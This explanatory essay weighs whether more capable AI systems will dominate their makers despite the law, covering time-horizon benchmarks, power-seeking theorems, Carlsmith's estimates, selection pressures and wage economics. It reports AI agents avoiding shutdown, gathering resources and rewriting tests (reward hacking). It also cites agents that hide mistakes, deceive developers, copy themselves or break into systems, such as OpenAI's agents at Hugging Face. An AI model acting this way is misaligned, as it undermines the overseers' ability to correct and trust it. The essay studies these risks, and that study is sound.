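# Whether advanced AI systems will outcompete their makers and disregard human rules, and what AI break-ins show

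## What does the claim say, and what is needed to judge it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work for which people use intelligence, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. Most of the systems people argue about today are built on a large language model, a program that engineers train on enormous amounts of text and then tune to follow instructions. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, for example to run code or browse the web, over many steps towards a goal. A chatbot that only explains why a spreadsheet shows the wrong total becomes an agent when it can open the file, correct a formula, check the total and try again.

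Some people hold that AI systems more capable than humans will dominate them whatever the law says, and that the AI systems already defeating cyber-defences (the locks, filters and monitoring that keep intruders out of computers) are the first sign of it. Put like that it sounds like a single thought, and it is tempting to take it or leave it whole. It contains four assertions:

1. AI systems will surpass people in the abilities that give power, such as planning, persuading, inventing, making money and fighting.
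2. That advantage will let them dominate people.
3. Human law, and whatever status it gives AI systems, will not restrain them.
4. Their success against cyber-defences already shows this.

Specialists who fear such an outcome often claim less. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Cotra describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, and she expects the resulting systems to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Her prediction depends on that loop and concerns what the systems could do, leaving open whether they would start the conflict. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people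 or the government would be overthrown. Neither of them bases the prediction on law or on break-ins. Mother Jones treats Christiano's date as an outlier. It reports that even within this small community most people put such extreme risks a few years away, and that many of the premises remain hotly contested.

### How the steps can come apart

AI systems could come to outdo people at everything from chemistry to diplomacy without dominating them, if people still controlled the power stations, bank accounts and off switches. Ability on that scale might lead to domination, but progress could stop before AI systems reach it. AI systems might break laws without ever growing strong enough to dominate anyone, as some people do. Very strong systems might obey the law because they had been made to keep human rules or had their own reasons for keeping them. AI systems might also come to dominate without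 breaking any law.

Each of those three assertions depends on the one before it, so doubts about them compound. For example, someone might give the growth of ability an 80% chance, domination an 80% chance if the ability is there, and the law's failure an 80% chance if both happen. That person should give all three together only about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). These numbers are only an illustration.

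The assertion about cyber-defences should not be multiplied with the other three numbers, because it concerns what present events prove. The forecast could come true even if the break-ins are no evidence for it. The break-ins matter to the extent that they should change one of those three numbers, and by how much has to be judged separately for each break-in.

### What evidence bears on each step

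Judging whether AI systems will surpass people depends partly on measurement. Researchers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and follow the scores over time. Programming is easy to score, but bargaining or holding an organisation together for a year is much harder, though these skills probably have more to do with power. Forecasts also depend on the pace of progress, and some of the evidence on pace is not public. After 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic, four METR researchers concluded in November 2026 that development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data.

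An evaluation can measure a system's capability, which is what it can do when it tries, or its propensity, which is what it tends to do in a given setting. People easily confuse the two. A locksmith can open most of the front doors in her street, but her neighbours feel safe because she doesn't. They could not learn this by testing her skill. They would have to know something about her habits, and ideally about what she does when she thinks nobody is watching.

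To dominate people, AI systems would need the capability to do so, and either a propensity to use it against people or circumstances in which it works against them anyway. The extreme case is takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot win back. Nobody can stage a takeover as an experiment, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from theory, economics, history, and how models behave when they face a small version of the choice to take control. Much of the theory relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Researchers who observe models look for misalignment, meaning a system acting on aims its makers did not intend, and reward hacking, meaning getting a good score in a way the task-setter did not intend. For instance, an agent asked to make a program pass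 its tests might rewrite the tests.

Law could restrain AI systems through the people and companies that own and run them, or it could place duties on the systems themselves. The second approach raises the question of legal personhood, which means having legal rights and duties, as people and companies do. A legal person need not resemble a human being. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, describes a campaign to make Antarctica and the Southern Ocean a legal person, and the 2026 dispute over AI companies in Argentina has raised the question for AI. Statutes and court rulings can settle an AI system's legal status, but the useful evidence on whether it would comply is what models do when a rule blocks their goal.

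Readers need several terms to follow the evidence on cyber-defences. A break-in is access to a computer system without its owner's permission. An intruder may exploit a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. A vulnerability is called a zero-day while the people who could fix it don't know about it. Testers measure attacks safely on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising them. They may also confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything else. Companies that offer a model to the public add safeguards, which are filters, monitoring and instructions that block harmful use. Testers may run a model with or without them.

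A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the test conditions. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the British government's AI Security Institute describes its test ranges as small, undefended company networks where the attacker already has a way in. It adds that its results do not show how the same abilities would fare against defended, real-world systems.

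Real incidents involve live targets, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Judging such an incident requires knowing who set the agent's goal and what the agent did to reach it. Any break-in is evidence of capability, and one that nobody ordered also bears on propensity.

### How capable AI systems are in December 2026

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when a leading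 model's horizon was around 50 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 had been about seven months. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in some twenty months, but the comparison is rough because METR added new and harder tasks along the way.

METR's method begins with people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent on each task six times, checks the runs for reward hacking, and fits a curve to the results. With *t* for the human time a task takes, the curve amounts to

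P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β fixes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the fraction is one half. A stricter standard gives a shorter horizon: success reaches 80% only where (t/h)^β has dropped to a quarter. If β were 1, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to under seven hours at 80%.

The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, though people often assume it has even odds on each one. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed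 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't represent equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 AI models that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

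The gaps in the tasks matter more for the claim about domination. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human who sets the standard is a newcomer to the project, more like a freelancer than an experienced employee. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list of gaps that METR's researchers found in the original tasks: none involved competing or coordinating with other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a scarce resource, and few punished mistakes. A struggle for power involves all of these, so a long horizon on such tasks is evidence about only some of the abilities the claim requires.

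METR has since added tasks that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which models had to design evaluations for METR's own research, and METR staff marked the results. None was good enough to use. METR rated the best, from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as borderline; a year earlier it had rated every model as clearly below the standard. METR has few tasks of this sort, and for most of the new suite it has only estimated how long the tasks take people.

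AI systems perform worse on ordinary work inside companies than the benchmark would suggest. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, on their own, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate was 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The task length at which agents succeed half the time on OpenAI's own work is therefore closer to three hours than to 27. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two models that lead its general index of capability.

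In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the horizon at 80% success on tasks inside the companies. It is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates in the style of METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, though they are extrapolated from a general capability score, not measured. If the horizon on company tasks grew at the benchmark's pace, it could reach the current benchmark level within roughly two years, since even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. But by Naam's reading of OpenAI's figures, the horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026, so the gap widened.

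## Why might more capable AI systems gain power over their makers?

Even if AI systems close the gap between benchmarks and real work and go on to outdo people at most of it, one would still need to explain why greater ability would give them power. The mathematician Alan Turing drew that connection in a 1951 lecture in Manchester. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and he expected them to surpass human abilities before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

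In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and most of the later argument is about that condition.

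In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether anyone gets such a lead depends on how far ahead the front-runner is and how fast the intelligence explosion happens. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of the next. If AI takes twenty years to go from human level to far beyond it, the second laboratory stays close behind throughout. If it takes three weeks, the leader finishes before the second laboratory starts, and for a few months nobody else has anything comparable.

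A group of people with an obedient AI system could hold such an advantage. To dominate its makers, the system itself must also act on aims that conflict with theirs.

### Why would an AI system seek power?

In 2012, Bostrom answered this question by combining two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a system could be a brilliant engineer and aim only to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue similar intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. The pi system could calculate more digits with more computers, and it would have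 to stop if someone switched it off. People own the computers and control the switch, so the system could come into conflict with them without any hostility.

If this is right, people can predict trouble without knowing an AI system's goals. That makes the argument powerful but also vulnerable, because it depends heavily on whether it holds for almost any goal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to define those words precisely. They use Markov decision processes, simplified worlds made of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number and stands in for the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. They ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

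A small example shows the idea. A cleaning robot can let itself be switched off for good, or it can stay on and settle in any one of three rooms. Only the place where it ends up matters. Give the four end states four different rewards, say 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. There are 24 ways to share out these numbers, and in six of them "off" gets the 0.9. In the other 18 some room is best, so the optimal policy is to stay on. The same holds if someone draws the reward of each end state independently from a single continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to come out on top, and if staying on leads to *n* end states while switching off leads to one,

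P(staying on is best) = n / (n + 1)

With three rooms this is 75%, and with 99 rooms it is 99%. The robot doesn't need to fear death to get this result, because staying on keeps many outcomes available and "off" is only one.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that does not need independent draws. They take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many shufflings favour each action. If the options one action leaves open include a copy of those another leaves open, with the states relabelled, then at least as many shufflings favour the first action as the second. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with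 the game's score.

They also define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

*V\** is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R(s)* is the reward for already being there, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't affect it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. *E* is the average over possible goals. If each state's reward is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently shut off has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two draws.

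The proof covers optimal policies in small, fully visible worlds, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) partly removes this limit. It extends the tendency to a wide range of decision procedures, including any whose choices depend on the expected value of outcomes, as long as changing the procedure's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. A system can also avoid shutdown without dominating anyone. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted optimal policies would gather resources at the expense of other agents, and they wrote that nobody yet formally understood when power-seeking disempowers others.

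### Does the theorem apply to real AI systems?

Counting reward functions predicts an agent's behaviour only if the count reflects how likely the agent is to have each one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that it does. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a value function that favours robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the options gives many more that favour crime. But he was never likely to have those values, because upbringing does not assign values at random, and neither does AI training. Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

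The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a region he calls Dreamland, where the agent can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If 97 such states replace "off" in the robot example, the best end state lies in Dreamland in 97% of cases. If this is a good guide to behaviour, engineers can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown loses its basis too.

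Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and still finds little convergence on the same means. In the model, every possible world satisfies the agent equally well on average, a given surplus above that average is as likely as an equal shortfall, and the value of one world is independent of the value of another. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. With more options or several decisions in a row, it leans weakly towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. In one example with three acts, its probabilities of preferring each are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, resources or new technology. For example, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by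 stopping to gather computers.

Gallow's result also assumes that the values an agent assigns to different possible worlds are independent, which is open to doubt. An agent that values milk in one world will probably value it in a nearly identical one. If goals come in families like this, an agent can again be likely to pursue a means that serves a whole family. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute one of the items that Gallow keeps, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

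Even if an agent were reliably biased towards power, that would not settle how much power it would seek or how much it would harm others to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that states seek power without obliterating all their competitors. The argument for takeover works only if agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

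These objections defeat the idea that intelligence alone leads to domination, whatever a system's goals. They do not show that the goals AI systems actually have will be safe, and the evidence on that is mixed. One simple agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that language models interpret what people mean much better than these agents did. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can give the right answer, but the break-ins of 2026 are more direct evidence than any conversation of how models tend to act.

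### Carlsmith's calculation

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The labels below are Thorstad's, and the last column gives the overall probability if that row's premise were certain and the other five estimates stayed the same.

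| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems with the intended aims are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking: some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 7.9% |
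| Disempowerment: this grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplied together, the estimates give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment move the result most. Raising either from 40% to 50% takes the total from 5.1% to 6.4%, whereas ten more points on incentives take it only to 5.8%. If both were certain, the total would be 32%.

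Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10% in 2022. Someone who thinks events have settled the questions of possibility and incentives, and who keeps his other original estimates, gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. Possibility is not quite settled, however, because Carlsmith meant systems that outperform the best people at things like strategy, persuasion and scientific research, and time horizons on software tasks measure only part of that.

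The law is not among Carlsmith's six premises. If it restrains AI systems at all, it does so by affecting two of his estimates: alignment difficulty, by making companies take more care over what they deploy, or disempowerment, by stopping power-seeking before it spreads. Whether AI systems would dominate people "whatever the law says" therefore depends mostly on these two estimates, which matter most and about which Carlsmith was least sure.

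### Is intelligence the same as power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the reasoning that makes human disempowerment by AI seem likely. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they define power as the ability to change one's environment and argue that writers on AI risk focus too much on intelligence and too little on power. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, though their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to technology and institutions, and argue that AI adds to human power in the same way. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

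Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can reach superhuman skill in the areas where it would matter. Machines far surpassed people at chess because the game is closed and more computation improves play. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance and missing information limit forecasters, and better reasoning cannot remove those limits.

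One argument is that AI systems can be controlled with methods engineers already use on dangerous machinery and computer networks: auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that cut a system off when it leaves its normal range, and giving each program only the access it needs. Organisations also hand over responsibility gradually, so a system that took orders absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone let it run a factory. This answers the story of a machine that destroys the world in pursuit of a trivial goal, because the story leaves out the years in which the machine would have had to prove reliable. The argument is weaker against a system that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards.

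In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. In the article, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing.

The main reply to the essay is that AI systems have advantages besides cleverness. They already work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A surgeon or a general takes decades to train, but a trained AI model can be copied without repeating its training. A company with one capable model can run as many copies as it has computers for, and it can give all of them any improvement that further training makes to one. In principle, copies can also divide up a project without the rivalries and misunderstandings that slow human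 organisations. A state with a million tireless officials, all trained alike, would be powerful even if none of them were a genius. Whether AI systems could gain influence this way by doing most of the work, without any struggle, is a question about economics.

The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the total thinking work done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than human thinking work. This changes little while the AI total is small. Once it rivals the human total, the combined effort begins to grow at roughly the AI rate, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Progress would be quick in mathematics and computer science and slower in fields that depend on expensive experiments, such as drug development.

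If AI sped up events, human decisions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century squeezed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to reply to the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision forced within a day would have been quite different and much riskier.

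Speed weakens controls that depend on people reading what a system has done, because a reviewer who checks logs once a week falls far behind agents that do a month's work in a day. Limits on what an agent can access work at any speed, provided they have no holes. How well ordinary controls work therefore depends on how much they rely on access limits rather than review, and on whether those limits hold against systems that are good at finding holes. Companies can use other AI systems as reviewers, which solves the problem of pace but requires them to trust those systems. The number of copies of an AI system is also physically limited, since every copy needs chips and electricity that people own, at least at first.

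### How fast could an advantage open?

Good's explosion and Bostrom's decisive lead both depend on AI speeding up its own development. The best public evidence for this is METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and that it covers well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check.

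The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Leaving out models that Anthropic has not released lowers the figure, but other choices in the analysis affect it more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later growth look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

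METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build a model, did not cause the speed-up. Its researchers estimate that AI caused around 80% of it, with much uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. As Infobae notes, METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual workers do. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

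The finding surprised specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz reads the report as a sign that AI could be improving itself without people in less than a year. That extrapolation assumes no major bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of any over the next 12 months, but said its view had changed several times during the assessment and that it had little confidence in the conclusion.

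A doubled pace of progress is not yet an explosion that would give anyone a decisive advantage. A developer that kept it up for a year while its rivals continued at the old rate would gain a lead equal to one year of progress at the old rate. That is a serious commercial lead and perhaps a military one, but rivals with the same tools would speed up too, and a constant doubled pace would leave governments some months to respond. The danger in Good's argument comes from acceleration that causes further acceleration, and a single estimate of the current rate cannot show whether the rate will keep rising.

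People also still run the process. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

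## Could AI systems outcompete people without breaking any law?

A decisive lead would let its holder seize control, but people could also lose control without anyone seizing it, by handing their work and decisions to AI systems that perform better or cost less. Suppose a haulage company lets an AI agent plan its routes, and later lets it set prices, choose suppliers and hire drivers. Each change saves money, and a manager approves each one. Rivals that keep people in those jobs have to charge more, so they lose customers until they copy the company or close. Ten years later, the managers approve plans they no longer understand, and no company in the trade can afford to return those jobs to people.

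In this scenario, nobody breaks a law and the agent doesn't need to want power. The outcome would be the same if every system did exactly what its owner asked, so the objections to instrumental convergence do not apply. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as often a gradual build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. The law would mostly help this process, since it enforces the contracts and protects the profits of whoever automates first. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) compares the business to short selling, in which investors profit when a price falls. Companies are betting, for the most part lawfully, that human labour will lose its value. People would have a less obvious reason to resist this than a takeover, because they would have to refuse something that each of them finds useful.

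### Would competition make AI systems selfish?

The haulage story assumes that the agents stay obedient. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition would also change their character through natural selection. He uses three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three, because companies adapt models to different jobs, developers build new versions on old ones, and users adopt some versions more widely than others. The conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks notes that web browsers evolved in much the same way. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology behind Google's Chrome.

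Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He imagines companies setting different limits for their agents. An agent told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will sometimes earn more and other companies will copy it. An agent that staff can easily switch off is also more likely to disappear than one that a company depends on for its daily operations.

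Small advantages of this kind compound. Suppose careful agents and corner-cutting agents start in equal numbers, and each round of copying multiplies the number of corner-cutters per careful agent by *r*. After *n* rounds the corner-cutters' share is

r^n / (r^n + 1)

If *r* is 1.2 because cutting corners gives selfish systems an advantage, they make up 86% of all agents after ten rounds. If inspections and lawsuits push *r* down to 0.9, they make up 26%, and their share keeps shrinking. These numbers are invented, but Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so the conditions alone don't determine whether selfish systems would win.

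The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar point with dogs in *The Selfish Machine?*. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs have more puppies than others, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people decided which dogs would breed. Boudry and Friederich count a species as domesticated while people control its reproduction. By that definition AI systems have been domesticated so far, since companies decide which models to build, release and withdraw. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because people have also bred fighting dogs, and armies will want lethal AI. But as long as people do the selecting, the result depends on what they select for.

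Competition between AI developers need not make their systems dangerous. Air travel became safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about crashes and regulators set standards. Boudry and Friederich recall that the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison is weakest where buyers cannot see the fault. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a customer whose AI agent hides its mistakes may be very satisfied with it. Hendrycks points out that people train models by rewarding the answers they believe are right, which also rewards models for telling them what they want to hear. Competition probably discourages dangerous behaviour that customers can see, but it may favour behaviour that stays hidden.

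The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in the journal PNAS in April 2026. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains that they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which AI systems multiply in the open without human control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of their paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports their warning that any imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They add that breeding cows for milk does not make them better at opening gates, but AI developers select for intelligence, which may make systems better at deceiving their developers and getting away.

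Boudry replied in the same journal that AI systems are still a long way from such a regime. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* by citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, though they accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour. For natural selection to take over, the copies would also have to differ from one another, find computers to run on, and keep multiplying for many generations while people tried to delete them. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that today's models have none of the drives that evolution gave animals, and that a model in use gains nothing by deceiving people, because its future spread does not depend on doing so. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He and his critics fear the same outcome and disagree mostly about how close it is.

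Keeping AI systems domesticated would not keep people in work, however. Tractors have no drives at all, and they replaced the horse.

### What would human work be worth?

Hendrycks doubts that AI systems would cooperate with people for long, because people would have little to offer in return. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, he observes. Economists have an answer to this, which David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries in 1817. Two parties can gain from trade even when one of them does everything better, as long as each specialises in what it gives up least to make. This is the principle of comparative advantage. Take two goods, A and B, and what a person and an AI system can make in an hour:

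| | A per hour | B per hour | A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI system | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The AI system is 100 times as productive as the person at making A and ten times as productive at making B. But it gives up 10 A for every B it makes, while the person gives up only 1. Suppose they trade at 5 A for each B. The person can make one B in an hour and trade it for 5 A, instead of making 1 A in that hour. The AI system's owner gets a B for 5 A instead of giving up 10. Both gain at any price between 1 and 10 A per B.

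The economics writer Noah Smith applied this to AI in a 2024 essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so people will use it where it is worth most and leave other work to humans, including work that AI could do better. Suppose an AI system could earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines. Using an hour to make 10 units of B instead would give up that $1,000, or $100 per unit, so a person who makes one unit an hour could earn up to $100 an hour. That wage could rise further as AI's best uses become more valuable.

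This works only while an hour of the AI system's work stays expensive. If an hour sells for $1,000 and costs $1 in chips and electricity, investors have a strong reason to build more chips. If they can keep adding computing power at that cost, competition pushes the price of an hour towards $1. At $1 an hour, the AI system makes ten B for 10 cents each, so no employer will pay a person more than 10 cents for the hour it takes them to make one. Comparative advantage still holds, because the person would earn only 1 cent an hour making A, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that covers the person's food.

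Those 10 cents would still buy 1 B or 10 A, so someone who needed only A and B would be no poorer than before. But people also need food, land and energy, and data centre owners would bid for land and energy too. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that gains from trade do not guarantee a wage people can live on. If AI in effect adds billions of workers while land, machines and raw materials grow more slowly, each extra worker adds less output and wages fall, unless better technology makes up the difference. Smith accepts that AI could outbid people for energy and suggests that governments could limit data centres' energy use. High wages would then depend on that policy as well as on comparative advantage.

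Some work could keep its price however cheap AI becomes, because people want a human to do it. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, yet people still pay to watch grandmasters. Parents may likewise want a human teacher for their children. The number of people who could live on such jobs depends on how much everyone else spends on them, which in turn depends on everyone else having an income.

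Wages could also rise for years before they fell. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sketches a simple model in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none is left for people. Wages in the model grow at first, because cheap AI raises output while the remaining human tasks are still indispensable, and collapse shortly before automation is complete.

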